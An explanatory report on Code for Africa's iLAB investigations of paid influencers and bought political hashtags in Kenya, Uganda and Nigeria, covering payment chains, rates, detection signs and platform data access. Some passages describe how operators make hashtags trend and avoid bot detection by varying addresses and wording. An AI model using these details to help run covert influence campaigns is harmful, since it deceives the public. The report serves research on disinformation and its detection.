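# Code for Africa's research on paid influencers and hashtag manipulation in African politics

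## What does Code for Africa investigate, and how is a political hashtag bought?

The journalist Justin Arenstein founded Code for Africa (CfA), a non-profit network of civic technology and data journalism teams. Its *About Us* page lists teams in more than 20 countries. Much of CfA's work, such as running open data portals and an air-quality sensor network and training journalists, has little to do with political messaging. iLAB, its team of data analysts and open-source researchers (people who work from publicly available material), studies covert campaigns on social media. iLAB belongs to the African Network of Centres for Investigative Reporting (ANCIR), a network of newsrooms that CfA manages and equips with forensic data tools.

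PesaCheck, a fact-checking project that Arenstein and Catherine Gicheru started in 2016, works alongside iLAB. According to PesaCheck's site, its staff check whether claims are true, while iLAB's analysts look for the people and accounts that made them spread. In 2020, CfA worked with the DT Institute and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) to set up the African Digital Democracy Observatory (ADDO), a coalition of research groups that study influence operations. ADDO's first purpose was to coordinate research on foreign propaganda in 21 African countries, according to *Transparency and trust* (Mwale et al., 2023).

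Bought hashtags are one of several things iLAB investigates. Allan Cheboi, the former KPMG forensic auditor who led the team, gave an overview in the slide presentation *Shadow Wars* (Cheboi, 2023). It covers hate speech around Kenya's 2022 election, pro-Russian networks in West Africa, opinion articles by writers with undisclosed Chinese state links, and the domestic "shadow economy" of paid political posting.

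### Who pays for the research

Several of Code for Africa's funders have a stake in what its investigators examine. Meta pays PesaCheck to check posts on Facebook and Instagram. PesaCheck's *Funding* page also lists Google's Jigsaw, the Gates Foundation, two UN agencies, and training programmes funded by the German and French states. In February 2026 Code for Africa advertised fellowships under a joint initiative with Norway's foreign ministry, with the stated aim of "detecting, disrupting and deplatforming malign actors" in southern Africa.

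*Battling Disinformation with Code for Africa* (Stempeck, 2023) reports CfA staff's account of how the organisation limits funders' influence. They said that every funding contract includes an independence clause, and that CfA avoids funders with obvious agendas, including certain governments. Even if the clauses work, they protect only what analysts conclude and don't affect which projects get funded. European foreign ministries have more reason to pay for research on Russian operations than on their own, so the balance of topics in CfA's output is weak evidence of the actual balance of operations (though Cheboi's slides do mention European ones). The conflict of interest is smaller when CfA investigates a hashtag that one Kenyan politician bought against another. It is greater when a platform's conduct is at issue, because Meta is both a funder and a company whose failures iLAB may have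 to report.

CfA also pays influencers. Its 2026 fellowships offer a monthly stipend to people with large followings who will share iLAB's and PesaCheck's findings. The public call names the sponsor and excludes anyone with party or government ties. Paying influencers is deceptive only when a campaign hides the payment.

### Terms, and how a burst of posts makes a hashtag trend

In this report, a paid influencer is a person with a social media following who takes money to post and usually does not disclose it. A sockpuppet account has an invented identity, and the person behind it often controls several. A bot is an account whose posting is wholly or largely automated. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour occurs when accounts act together while misleading others about who they are or who directs them. Astroturfing is making a sponsored campaign look like spontaneous public support. Copy-paste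 posting means that many accounts publish the same or nearly the same text. Attribution means establishing who runs, orders or pays for a campaign.

Hashtag manipulation is coordinated posting meant to push a hashtag into a platform's list of trending topics. On Twitter, now X, that list favours topics whose volume is rising suddenly over topics with a steady following, so two thousand posts can make a hashtag trend if they appear in one morning but not if they are spread over a week. Only a limited number of hashtags trend in Kenya on a given day, and those that do reach people who follow none of the accounts behind them. Some of these people reply, if only to object, and their posts add to the count. Cheboi describes this kind of feedback loop, which organisers strengthen by mentioning leading candidates or adding hashtags that are already popular.

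The best early measurement of how few posts it takes to make a hashtag trend came from outside CfA. Mozilla Foundation fellows Odanga Madung and Brian Obilo studied Kenyan Twitter in May and June 2021, when the government was promoting a package of constitutional changes called the Building Bridges Initiative. They followed 11 hashtags that attacked the initiative's opponents, mainly activists, judges and journalists, and interviewed influencers who had taken part. The hashtags drew 23,606 tweets and retweets from 3,742 accounts, according to an article on the study in The Elephant, a Kenyan publication. That is an average of about 2,100 posts per hashtag, and 8 of the 11 trended. Typically, a hashtag had almost no posts, then one sharp burst with synchronised timestamps, then none.

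Those timestamps are good evidence of coordination, and the interviews are evidence of payment. VICE World News' *Verified Twitter users in Kenya are being paid to spread disinformation* reported that the study's two researchers did not know where the money came from. They found little sign that the campaigns changed anyone's opinion, but they did see activists posting less.

### From sponsor to payment

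Cheboi traces Kenya's trade in paid political influencing to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The British consultancy used the personal data of millions of Facebook users to target political advertising, and journalists later exposed its part in Kenya's 2017 election. In Global Voices' *How to use social media to win an election*, Cheboi recalls that local influencers heard the firm had earned millions and asked why they should not get that money themselves. Few people in 2017 had thought of influencing as profitable political work, but Cheboi says it had become fashionable by 2022.

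In *Influence for Hire in Africa*, Cornelissen, Findlay and Scholtz (2026) give a different origin. They write that many of the most skilled operators learned their skills in youth and reform movements, such as Nigeria's #EndSARS protests against police brutality, and later sold them. This is compatible with the earlier account, which explains the price of the work rather than the operators' skill. But one of the movements they name, the Kenyan protests against the Finance Bill, peaked in 2024, three years after Madung and Obilo found a working market.

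A campaign starts with a client's brief, which according to Cornelissen and colleagues sets out objectives, target audiences, a timetable and deliverables. The client rarely deals with the people who post. Gordon Opiyo, a consultant working with supporters of William Ruto, then deputy president and a presidential candidate, said in BBC's *Kenya election* (2022) that the main sponsors stay detached and sign no formal contract. But two Kenyan bloggers interviewed for AFP Fact Check's *Hashtags for hire* said they signed contracts and nondisclosure agreements that they had no chance to review, and received laptops and phones with pre-registered lines.

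An intermediary, sometimes a marketing agency, stands between the client and the influencer. DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) traced more than fifty accounts to what appeared to be one marketing firm's initiative. These intermediaries are a large part of why attribution is so hard. Madung pointed out in Maldita.es' *New evidence of thriving ‘disinformation industry’ on Twitter is worrying* (2022) that they pay by mobile money and issue no invoices or receipts, so even a record of a transfer would not prove what the money was for.

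The intermediary then recruits influencers. Opiyo's crews look for "microinfluencers" with between 10,000 and 500,000 followers, and many of those who accept are university students in their twenties. The recruits join a group chat, usually on WhatsApp, where the organisers give them the hashtag, photographs and talking points, and tell them which posts to engage with and whom to attack. The organisers sometimes supply finished tweets and sometimes let the influencers choose the wording.

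Each recruit may bring several accounts. A man whom Amnesty International's *This Fear, Everyone Is Feeling It* (2025) calls John runs paid campaigns on X for political and commercial clients. He describes a network of about 20 people who each operate a dozen or more accounts, with spares in case X suspends some. Each account needs 10,000 followers, which can take a year to build up. Madung and Obilo heard that campaigns can avoid this wait by renting verified accounts, whose owners take a share of the fee. They saw screenshots offering such accounts, but every owner they contacted denied renting theirs out.

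John's network starts by 6 a.m., when users begin to browse. It posts similar messages every few minutes and amplifies its own posts, producing up to 3,000 in a morning, or about a dozen for each of its 240 accounts. Afterwards the participants send screenshots as proof of work, and the organisers pay them by mobile money or phone credit, though they sometimes fail to pay. Nick, a Nairobi freelancer, told the BBC that political jobs are notorious for non-payment.

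People do most of this work. Cornelissen and colleagues consider automated networks the smaller part of the business, though Cheboi's slides list "armies" of bots among the tools. A practical reason, according to the Kenyan blogger Cyprian Nyakundi, quoted by Global Voices, is that the platform will flag accounts as bots unless they have different IP addresses and locations and word their posts differently.

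### What the work pays

Nearly all the published rates rest on what participants told reporters or researchers, often anonymously, and they cover very different jobs.

| Source and period | Who is paid | Reported rate in Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla Foundation, 2021 | Ordinary participant | $10–15 a day for three campaigns |
| The Elephant, 2021 | Supervisor of hashtags | Retainer of up to $500 a month |
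| BBC, 2022 | Aspiring influencer | 1,000 shillings (about £7) for a few hours |
| Global Voices, 2022 election | Influencers hired by Ruto's party | About 1,000 shillings a campaign; about 50,000 a month |
| AFP Fact Check, 2022 election | Blogger hired by Raila Odinga's side | 100,000 shillings a month |
| BBC, 2022 | Top influencer or strategist | 5 million shillings from three jobs in a month, shared with smaller influencers |
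| Amnesty International, 2025 | Network of about 20 people | 25,000–50,000 shillings a day in total |

Amnesty International's full report gives 25,000 to 50,000 Kenyan shillings (KES) a day as the total cost of paying around 20 people. The wording in its press release, *Authorities weaponized social media and digital tools to suppress Gen Z protests*, is "around 20 people paid between 25,000 to 50,000 KES" per day, which could mean each of them. Split evenly, the total comes to between 1,250 and 2,500 shillings each, or roughly $10 to $20, before any organiser's cut. That is close to what Mozilla's and the BBC's interviewees reported. John also claimed that a government contact sets the key messages, though this is one anonymous man's testimony. Kenya's interior minister, Kipchumba Murkomen, replied to Amnesty that the government does not sanction harassment or violence, but he did not address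 paid posting.

The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa, beware the dangers that digital influence poses for elections* mentions influencers reportedly earning thousands of dollars a day in 2022, far more than the other published figures. Payments that large make sense only for people who control a campaign's budget and pay others out of it.

Nyakundi estimates that making a hashtag trend used to take about 20 accounts and now takes more than 30, which together publish over 1,600 posts in about two hours. With exactly 30 accounts and 1,600 posts, each account would post about 53 times, or once every two and a quarter minutes. At the BBC's figure of 1,000 shillings per account, the labour would cost about 30,000 shillings. This is a rough illustration, not the price of any known campaign. It excludes the organisers' fees and assumes one person per account. If each person ran ten accounts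 for a single fee, three people could do the job for 3,000 shillings.

In 2021 an agency selling Twitter advertising in Kenya charged $3,500 a day for a promoted trend, which appears on the list of trends as an advertisement. John's network costs its client $190 to $390 a day, about a tenth of that price or less, and produces a trend that looks like public opinion.

### Hired bloggers in Nigeria

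Nigerian interviewees describe similar work with a wider range of rewards. For *Nigeria elections 2023*, the BBC interviewed two party whistle-blowers, a strategist and a politician. They said parties paid influencers in cash, to avoid a paper trail, and with gifts, government contracts and political appointments. The politician, whom the BBC calls Godiya, put the largest payment at 20 million naira (about $45,000) "for delivering a result". Campaign staff assigned false stories, tracked how they performed and sometimes supplied finished tweets to post at set times. The three main parties, the governing All Progressives Congress (APC), the People's Democratic Party and the Labour Party, did not reply to the BBC's questions.

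AFP's estimate for prominent Nigerian influencers is much lower, at up to 500,000 naira (about $1,000) a month. One blogger told AFP Fact Check that the APC had him on its payroll until the election ended. Rabiu Biyora, the only one of AFP's six interviewees to use his own name, acknowledged payments from politicians and had posted a photograph of what he said was an APC contract. Biyora had denied to the BBC that he received gifts for switching sides, and he stopped responding when its reporters showed him a 2019 Facebook post in which he mentioned a car and money. A third blogger said he had been paid to publish damaging stories about the rivals of Peter Obi, Labour's candidate. Labour's spokesman, Obiora Ifoh, agreed that the party had used bloggers but said, "We didn't pay them, they came on their own."

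## How do its investigators tell a coordinated campaign from real support?

iLAB's analysts use earlier fact-checks as points from which to map the network that spreads a claim, according to Stempeck. In DW Akademie's *Disinformation campaigns* (2021), Cheboi listed what they ask: whether an account is a bot, whether other accounts amplified its posts in a coordinated way, and who the "puppet masters" are. Public posts can often settle the questions about behaviour. They seldom settle who is behind it.

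### From alert to publication

Watchlists supply many of the alerts that start an inquiry. Before Kenya's 2022 election, CfA led a UN-supported consortium that monitored hate speech and incitement. CfA's *Online Election Monitoring in Kenya* reports that the team mapped 15,980 candidates and other entities and found 6,199 of them on social media, including 4,613 on Facebook and 20 on TikTok. When content from influential accounts went viral, analysts received an alert by email or on Slack. They also searched for 169 words and phrases used as hate speech, which CfA compiled partly from the terms of Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission. Between 31 May and 20 October they identified 893 cases of hate speech and incitement. This total doesn't measure coordination or payment, because one person can write such a post unprompted.

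Analysts also watch the list of trending hashtags, because watchlists and word lists will both miss a paid hashtag if unknown accounts use it to praise a minister politely. Cheboi's slides link to the data file of trending hashtags from hashtag_monitor, an open-source CfA program. The slides give no rule for separating suspicious hashtags from ordinary ones, so it is safer to treat the program as a record of what trended than as a detector.

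The time a hashtag appears is another clue. One CfA researcher has observed that many campaigns start between 6 and 7 a.m., when it is easier to trend. The Elephant reports that #KatibaMbichi appeared on Kenyan Twitter at around 6 a.m. on 24 June 2021 and rose to become the top trend. But real arguments also start at that hour, in response to breakfast radio and the morning papers.

Analysts then collect the posts. iLAB used to do this with spreadsheets and Python scripts, according to *Code for Africa*, a customer story by Meltwater, whose media-monitoring service replaced much of that work. Stempeck's list of iLAB's tools also includes Meta's CrowdTangle, which tracked public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and CivicSignal, CfA's own system for following news stories. In Code for Africa's *iLAB’s fight against disinfo in the era of new technologies* (2022), Cheboi complained that social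 media monitoring tools are designed for marketing and public relations. An investigator needs to know who mentioned a topic first, which matters less to a marketer who mostly wants to know how many people mention a brand.

The posts that started a campaign have often been deleted by the time investigators look for them. *Troll Tracker* (Cheboi and Kiplangat, 2021) explains that organisers delete them once ordinary users have taken up the campaign, as happened with the South African anti-immigrant hashtag #PutSouthAfricansFirst. Platforms also remove some of them. CfA built TrollTracker to keep the evidence. A user adds a Twitter account to a watchlist, and the tool copies its existing tweets and each new one as it appears. If the account later deletes a tweet, the tool marks the stored copy as deleted and displays it. It can't recover tweets deleted before the account was added, so it works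 best against people who have run campaigns before.

HumAngle's *Nigeria’s 2023 Elections And The Undercurrents Of Coordinated Internet Campaigns* (2023), which the Nigerian newsroom produced with mentoring from a CfA training programme, shows the remaining steps. On the night of the presidential election, false results for four areas of Lagos spread on Twitter. HumAngle traced them to an account created around the election and since deleted. By comparing the tweets' texts and times, it found that 37 other accounts had pasted the same tweet within three hours. It then checked account histories and found that one of the accounts had joined in September 2022, started posting in February and fallen silent within months.

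The official account of the APC's presidential campaign council also posted the figures. This links the party's campaign to the spread of the claim but doesn't show that the campaign invented the numbers or paid anyone. HumAngle could not get a comment from the council's spokesman. When someone challenged one of the accounts repeating the claim, its owner replied that the figures came from the council's account, so some people who repeated the claim may have believed it.

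iLAB passes its findings to PesaCheck and to partner newsrooms, and adapts them for other readers. Stempeck reports that policymakers want the broad narratives, Meta wants specific examples on its own platforms, and governments may want to know whom to punish. That last use makes a false positive dangerous, since a sincere activist wrongly labelled as part of a network could face more than a suspended account.

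### The five signs, and what else could explain them

In 2024 three iLAB analysts wrote *Malicious actors*, a guide for voters published in Daily Maverick. It lists five signs of a coordinated campaign: suspicious timing, identical text, a suspicious posting history, identity signals and impersonation. Some of these signs are much stronger evidence than others.

Timing is the strongest evidence of coordination. At 22:57:34 on 17 January 2024, a Facebook page in Mali posted about Russia's wish for talks between Ecowas (the West African regional bloc) and the Sahel states. Six other Malian pages published the same post six seconds later, at 22:57:40. If each had posted independently at a random moment in the next hour, the chance of all six posting within those six seconds would be (6/3600)^6, or about 2 in 10^17.

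This is only an illustration, because people don't post at random moments. An event or broadcast can prompt many of them to post around the same time. But people reacting independently rarely post within the same few seconds, so the timing suggests shared control or scheduling, though not payment. A publisher that openly owns seven pages could produce the same pattern with one click, and an analyst has to rule that out before calling the pages deceptive. The Malian pages, whose post drew 1,936 views, mostly presented themselves as news outlets and personal blogs.

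Regular timing can also expose a single automated account. HumAngle found one that promoted a candidate for governor of Akwa Ibom, a state in southern Nigeria, every five minutes from 10 p.m. on 7 March 2023 until 2:45 p.m. on 9 March, 505 tweets in all. A person posting by hand would have had to stop for sleep during those 41 hours. But scheduling software is legal and common, and one automated account does not amount to a coordinated network.

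The Daily Maverick guide cites 13 Facebook posts from 23 November 2023 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo as an example of identical text. The posts repeated a claim that North Kivu's provincial government had obstructed presidential candidate Moïse Katumbi's donations to displaced people. People in the country managed most of the accounts. The obvious innocent explanation is that supporters copied text they agreed with from a shared source, such as a party statement or a forwarded WhatsApp message.

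Copied mistakes can show that people didn't write the same thing independently. HumAngle found that 13 accounts copied another user's tweet about Nigeria's incoming president in April 2023, including a lowercase "i" where the writer meant "I". A retweet would have credited the author, but each account pasted the sentence and presented it as its own opinion. That is harder to explain as ordinary enthusiasm, although people do steal popular tweets to gain followers.

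Posting history is more ambiguous. The guide advises readers to be wary of accounts devoted to one political agenda, citing two Facebook pages that regularly posted about Biafra, the secessionist cause in south-eastern Nigeria. In March 2023 both alleged that a Russian hacker had targeted the electoral commission's database. But committed campaigners also post constantly about one cause, and hired accounts may cover unrelated subjects. DFRLab found Kenyan accounts in political campaigns that had also promoted a supermarket chain and a brand of flour. Cheboi's slides describe sockpuppet networks that serve several clients, which makes them harder for automated tools to identify. Looking for single-issue accounts will therefore turn up sincere campaigners more readily than hired ones, and an abrupt switch between unrelated clients is better evidence that an account is hired.

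Identity signals, such as national flags and divisive political hashtags, are the weakest of the five. The guide's example is #ZanuPfMustGo, a slogan against Zimbabwe's ruling party before the 2023 election. But the guide also describes it as one of the opposition parties' main hashtags, and real supporters used it because they wanted Zanu-PF out of power. The hashtag alone is evidence only of a political opinion. An analyst would need other evidence, such as synchronised posts or concealed operators, to show a coordinated campaign.

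Polity's *What's the harm in a hashtag?* (2021) concluded that traffic on #VoetsekANC, which tells South Africa's governing African National Congress to get lost, was organic, even though mentions rose in regular spikes and accounts with many followers joined in every week. Leaders of the left-wing Economic Freedom Fighters and the centrist Democratic Alliance had both used the hashtag, as had conservative, libertarian and nationalist accounts, and the spikes tended to follow failures of public services or corruption stories. Rivals with so little in common are unlikely to share an organiser. However, a hashtag that appeals to only one party may also be sincere.

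Once an analyst has excluded labelled parody and fan accounts, impersonation is good evidence of deception but not of coordination. During Kenya's 2022 election, fake accounts posed as electoral commission chair Wafula Chebukati, commissioner Juliana Cherera and Jubilee Party vice-chair David Murathe. According to the guide, these accounts posted inflammatory claims to go viral and gain followers. An account with many followers can be sold or rented whatever its owner believes, so an impostor may be working alone and for no politician.

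### When real supporters organise

Kenya's protests against the 2024 Finance Bill are a hard test for these methods, because the protesters did many of the things that the guide treats as suspicious. Global Voices' *How Kenyans are using AI during protests* describes how volunteers organised "retweet chains" on X and WhatsApp to get #RejectFinanceBill2024 and #OccupyParliament trending. Members of parliament received thousands of identical messages urging them to oppose the bill. The campaign was coordinated, but it did not meet the definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which requires deception, because the volunteers were openly recruiting supporters for a cause they believed in.

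The ratio of retweets to original posts does not distinguish a coordinated campaign from real support. *The #Reject Revolution*, by the Kenyan digital consultancy Nendo, counted 24,989,246 posts on X about a mass protest between 12 June and 1 July 2024. Retweets made up 89.64% of them and original posts 2.79%. *How disinformation was used to target protesters, activists and journalists in Tanzania*, by Africa Uncensored, a newsroom that works with iLAB, examined a campaign against CNN and its correspondent Larry Madowo, who had exposed police killings of protesters. Only 105 of about 3,200 posts were original, or 3.3%, which the newsroom treated as a key characteristic of sponsored astroturfing. It may well be right about the campaign, since the same accounts also spread doctored pictures of Madowo. But the low share of original posts does not support that conclusion, because the share in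 the mass protest was even lower.

The number of participants is more informative. Nendo counted 410,508 authors, while the 11 Kenyan hashtags that Madung and Obilo studied in 2021 involved 3,742 accounts in total. DFRLab's *How Kenya’s tax bill protests spread online* (2024) independently found more than 400,000 users engaging with #RejectFinanceBill2024, mostly by reposting. Faking that many participants would be very expensive. A low count doesn't show that a campaign was hired, though, because sincere movements can also be small.

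The pattern of a hashtag's traffic can also mislead investigators. Paid hashtags tend to spike and then disappear, but DFRLab's data show that #RejectFinanceBill2024 also collapsed after its peak on 25 June, because President Ruto agreed to withdraw the bill and users moved on to demanding his resignation. An analyst who had only the graph could have wrongly concluded that the hashtag was paid for. That mistake would have suited the government, whose spokesman was claiming that foreign funders had sponsored some of the protesters.

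### Why posts rarely reveal the payer

Posts show investigators account names, texts, times and interactions, but the evidence of payment is in mobile-money records, contracts and private chats. Platforms can compare the phone numbers, devices and internet addresses behind accounts, which outside researchers normally cannot see. Cheboi said in 2022 that the real owners of sockpuppet accounts are difficult to trace, and that WhatsApp content is extremely difficult to track or attribute when researchers are not in the group. His team did monitor some closed political groups during Kenya's election, but organisers do not necessarily hand out money in the same groups where members discuss rallies.

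Even good commercial clues lead only to the intermediary. DFRLab concluded that at least 29 of the Kenyan accounts appeared to have been hired by, to be working with, or to be using one marketing firm, but none of these relationships identifies a political client. Asking who benefits doesn't help much either, because an ally seeking favour could buy a hashtag for a politician who never asked for it. It took an interview with Amnesty International, in which a participant described the work, to establish that people were paid to push #RutoMustGoOn against the protesters' #RutoMustGo.

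### Less data and less money

Since 2023, researchers have lost much of the data these methods depend on. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) reports that Twitter, after Elon Musk bought it, announced in 2023 that it would end free academic access to its data, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024. TrollTracker relied on Twitter's data feed, and CrowdTangle was one of iLAB's main tools. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists a change to TrollTracker's interface code as late as February 2025, but that doesn't show that the tool still receives posts.

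The replacements suit few African investigators. *The Data Transparency Crisis*, by the Brazilian research laboratory NetLab UFRJ, estimates costs of $72,500 under the prices X introduced in 2026, with a cap of 2 million posts a month. Under that cap, collecting the posts in Nendo's study would take more than a year. Meta's successor to CrowdTangle, the Meta Content Library, does not let researchers export data, and applicants need approval from an ethics board. Tech Policy Press' *The World's Growing Information Black Box* points out that most civil society groups, unlike universities, have no such board. TikTok restricts its research access to the United States and Europe.

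Commercial services such as Meltwater are still available, but Research ICT Africa (2024) objected that they are very costly and offer a limited range of data. It also warned that samples taken from outside a platform are poor at revealing coordination. In the Malian case, for example, a random sample of one post in ten would have about a 15% chance of including at least two of the seven matching posts, and one post alone would not show coordination. More than 50 African organisations have asked platforms for the access that researchers elsewhere receive. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can An Alliance Get Access to Platform Data for African Researchers?*, X, Meta, Google and TikTok were invited to talks in Cape Town but sent nobody.

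Money has become scarcer too. The Star's *US anti-disinformation guardrails fall in Trump's first 100 days* (2025) reported that the US government had slashed funding for disinformation research. Stempeck had named the US aid agency, USAID, and the State Department among the users of iLAB's work, but neither article gives a figure for iLAB's own losses. TechCabal's *Meta’s fact-checking pivot may fuel disinformation and threaten hundreds of jobs* (2025) reported fears that African fact-checkers would lose a major source of income after Meta decided in January 2025 to end outside fact-checking in the United States. Because iLAB maps networks from existing fact-checks, cuts at PesaCheck would leave iLAB's analysts with fewer places to start.

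## What have they found in national politics, and how did platforms respond?

iLAB's best evidence on domestic politics comes from Kenya, where it has repeatedly found accounts acting together but has seldom shown who paid them. In Uganda investigators did connect a campaign to the government, though Facebook and DFRLab made that connection. Most of the Nigerian research that carries CfA's name is the work of newsrooms it mentored or supported.

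### Kenya's political trolls, 2021

In September 2021, nearly a year before Kenya's general election, Cheboi told DW Akademie that his team was tracking trolls and paid influencers on Twitter for an iLAB inquiry called "Online political trolls". Every day, the team saw suspicious hashtags trend against the president, the deputy president or other public figures. Bots amplified the messages. Many of the pictures were visibly doctored, but Cheboi thought they still influenced people who had just joined Twitter and had no strong political opinions.

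He did not say how many accounts were involved, name any clients or explain how iLAB knew that anyone was paying the influencers. Madung and Obilo's study from the same year is much better evidence of paid influencing because it includes post counts and interviews.

### #StopHooliganism in Uganda, 2020–21

Ugandan police arrested Bobi Wine, a singer and opposition politician, on 3 November 2020, minutes after he became an official presidential candidate. In DFRLab's *Pro-government accounts use old images to depict Ugandan protesters as hooligans* (2020), Tessa Knight traced the Twitter campaign that followed. At 1:25 a.m. on 4 November, an account posted two tweets with the hashtag #StopHooliganism, which only a handful of accounts in India had used before. The account, whose name resembled a Ugandan radio presenter's, had posted nothing from April to October.

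Within an hour it posted a photograph of a soldier on a burning road as proof of what Wine's supporters were doing. PesaCheck found that the picture dated from 2011. Another account posted the same picture 11 times. The hashtag reached nearly 20 million impressions around this arrest and again around Wine's second arrest on 18 November, although impressions count possible viewings, not people. After Wine's release, many of the same accounts switched to #BeautifulUganda and invited tourists to visit while foreign media were reporting deaths in the protests.

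iLAB called its own inquiry "Uganda in Crisis", and Africa Uncensored released a video titled *Uganda In Crisis: The Documented Misinformation*. Cheboi told DW Akademie that the online campaign led to Wine's arrest, which triggered protests in which at least 54 people died. Knight's timeline contradicts the first part of this for the arrest on 3 November, because the hashtag's Ugandan campaign started afterwards. It was already circulating before the second arrest, but that doesn't show that tweets influenced the police, who cited coronavirus rules.

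There is unusually strong evidence of who was behind a network that promoted Ugandan President Yoweri Museveni. Facebook removed the network in January 2021. DFRLab's *Social media disinformation campaign targets Ugandan presidential election* (2021) describes it as a mixture of public relations firms, news organisations and inauthentic accounts. WTOP's *Uganda accuses Facebook of interfering in tense polls* (2021) reports that Facebook linked the network to Uganda's information and communications technology ministry. Don Wanyama, a presidential spokesman, objected that Facebook had blocked Museveni's campaigners, especially those who wrote in Luganda.

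The government's media centre then confirmed on Twitter that government employees owned accounts that Facebook had removed. DFRLab's *Facebook removes inauthentic assets linked to Ugandan government* (2021) identified five of them as staff of a government communications centre, two of whom had used #StopHooliganism in November. So state employees took part in the campaign, though it remains unclear who ordered it and whether anyone was paid extra. The German political foundation KAS also judged the government the biggest digital manipulator in Ugandan elections, and found no evidence that the opposition had used such tactics to a similar extent.

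Cheboi credited iLAB's work with getting some harmful content removed from Facebook. But Code for Africa's own account, *Debunking election disinformation during Uganda's internet shutdown* (2021), credits DFRLab's investigation with the removal of the network. PesaCheck's contribution to DFRLab's published analysis was to check the 2011 photograph.

### Kenya's 2022 election

During the 2022 campaign, #RutoMalizaUfungwe, Swahili for "Ruto, finish your term and go to jail", became the top trend on Twitter. The BBC reported iLAB's finding that a core of new and apparently fake accounts had promoted it. Many of these accounts referred to the violence after the 2007 election, over which Ruto had stood trial at The Hague, and some posts contained hate speech. The BBC article does not give the number of accounts. An organiser would use new accounts to replace suspended ones, but real users also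 join before an election, so an account's age alone would not show that it is fake.

The fact that Ruto's main rival, Raila Odinga, stood to gain from the hashtag does not prove that he was behind it. The attacks on the electoral commission show why such inferences are risky. CfA found efforts to discredit the commission on TikTok and in anonymous articles on WhatsApp. Its chair, Wafula Chebukati, appeared in most of the manipulated pictures and videos, which implied that he was allied with Ruto's party. This seems to point to Odinga's side, but the BBC also interviewed Isaac, a Ruto promoter who said he was paid to post 30 tweets a day and who had pushed a hashtag alleging that Chebukati could not be trusted. Either camp may have wanted an excuse to reject the result.

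An account's past loyalties can be just as misleading because, as Cheboi reported, operators reuse sockpuppet networks for several clients. An influencer whom the BBC calls Alex said he might spread falsehoods about a politician one day and praise that politician's opponents on another, depending on who was paying.

Some of the deception was not done for political clients. Besides the accounts impersonating Chebukati and other officials, CfA saw a growing number of pages posing as news outlets such as Citizen TV. Many of these pages were clickbait businesses that used inflammatory stories to make money.

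AFP Fact Check got closer to the sponsors by interviewing participants. Two bloggers, one who said he had worked for Odinga and one for Ruto, claimed to have masterminded trends such as #RutosLyingTongue and #RailaHatesMtKenya. Their accounts are evidence of payment and political sponsorship, although both men were anonymous and one said the money came through intermediaries. Such interviews are also riskier than counting posts. According to ICFJ, an American journalism non-profit that supported the investigation, someone allegedly tapped the AFP reporter's phone.

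### Mapema and its own influencers

CfA identified 893 cases of hate speech and incitement around Kenya's 2022 election through a monitoring project called Mapema (Swahili for "early"). This figure is not a count of paid campaigns. CfA's partners were Shujaaz, a youth media company, and AIfluence, an influencer marketing company, with support from the UN's development programme and human rights office. If Cheboi's total of 812 validated cases covers the same period, the National Cohesion and Integration Commission, a Kenyan state body, accepted about nine in ten of the cases CfA identified.

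Most cases came from Facebook and Twitter, and the number fell markedly after the results were announced. Cheboi believed the platforms contained far more such material than his team had found. Some of it was in closed chat groups, where more than 15,000 messages could appear during a heated debate and supporters of both sides used banned hate speech terms.

Mapema also recruited small influencers through AIfluence. They shared fact-checks, reminded followers that every election has a loser, and urged them to stay calm until the Supreme Court ruled on the result. Code for Africa's review of the project gives the size of AIfluence's network as over 3,000 influencers in one passage and over 200 in another, without explaining the difference. It reports that the campaign reached 8.5 million people and 459,000 engaged with it, but these numbers don't show whether anyone became more peaceful. The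 review also doesn't state whether the influencers were paid or told followers who was behind the messages. If the influencers hid a sponsor, Mapema would have used one of the methods that iLAB investigates, though for a better cause.

CfA held 11 training sessions for the commission's staff on monitoring and investigating social media, and its analysts spent 16 days in the commission's offices. A body that polices hate speech needs these skills, but a government could also use them to identify its critics. There is no evidence that this happened. Cheboi told Global Voices that the collaboration was an improvement on earlier elections.

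### The 2025 hashtags against Kenyan activists

By 2025 activists had become the main targets. The Standard's *Weaponising the feed* (2025) carries an AFP investigation in which fact-checkers identified seven hashtags on X before deadly protests that June.

| Hashtag | Occasion | Main message | Estimated views |
|---|---|---|---|
| #BBCForChaos | April, after a BBC documentary on police brutality | Activists are "paid puppets" | 5.3 million |
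| #ToxicActivists | April, after the same documentary | Activists are "paid puppets" | 365,000 |
| #AsanteSamia | Around May, when Tanzania detained two human rights campaigners | Praise for Tanzania's president; false stories about Kenyan activists | About 1.5 million |
| #DogsOfWar | After Tanzania deported the campaigners | The philanthropist George Soros funds them | Not given |
| #PaidActivism, #CommercialActivismKE, #ShunFakeActivismKE | Just before the anniversary of the 25 June 2024 protests | Activists exploit the movement for publicity and grants | Not given |

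One target was Rose Njeri, a software developer whom the authorities jailed for four days after she built a tool that helped Kenyans object to a finance bill. Posts falsely claimed that she had trained in "ethical hacking" in Estonia and linked her to a Russian cyber group. Some campaigns also used AI-generated news clips.

Moffin Njoroge, a data analyst at CfA, told AFP that many posts had appeared simultaneously or within seconds of each other, which is the best evidence of coordination in the case. Njoroge also noted "automated behaviour", with some accounts posting more than 100 times a day under a single hashtag. One account posted #AsanteSamia 226 times. If it did so in one 16-hour day, that is about one post every four minutes, which a person could manage by hand. Those 226 posts are still far more than the dozen or so that each account in John's network, described by Amnesty International,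 produces in a morning.

Some of the accounts that started these campaigns had a record of promoting the government. The account that started #ToxicActivists, for example, had earlier pushed #BoldRuto in support of the Finance Bill 2025. Its owner may be a sincere supporter or may work for one, and an account's history isn't enough to tell which.

Alphonce Shiundu, Kenya editor of the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, told AFP he believed the campaigns were state-affiliated because officials' statements and the online attacks always seemed to converge. But supporters may repeat what officials say without being told to.

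Testimony about other work makes state involvement plausible. Jim, who worked as an influencer for Ruto's 2022 campaign, told Global Voices that he now had a salaried job at State House, the president's office, where his team ran hashtags such as #RutoDelivers. One of AFP's anonymous bloggers said he was still working with Ruto's administration. John also described a government contact to Amnesty International. None of them was discussing the seven hashtags, so it remains unknown who ordered or paid for those.

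The effect on voters is unknown too, since views don't measure persuasion. Njeri said she no longer felt free, but she had also been in jail and believed state agents were following her, so her fear can't be attributed to the hashtags alone.

### Thinner evidence from Nigeria

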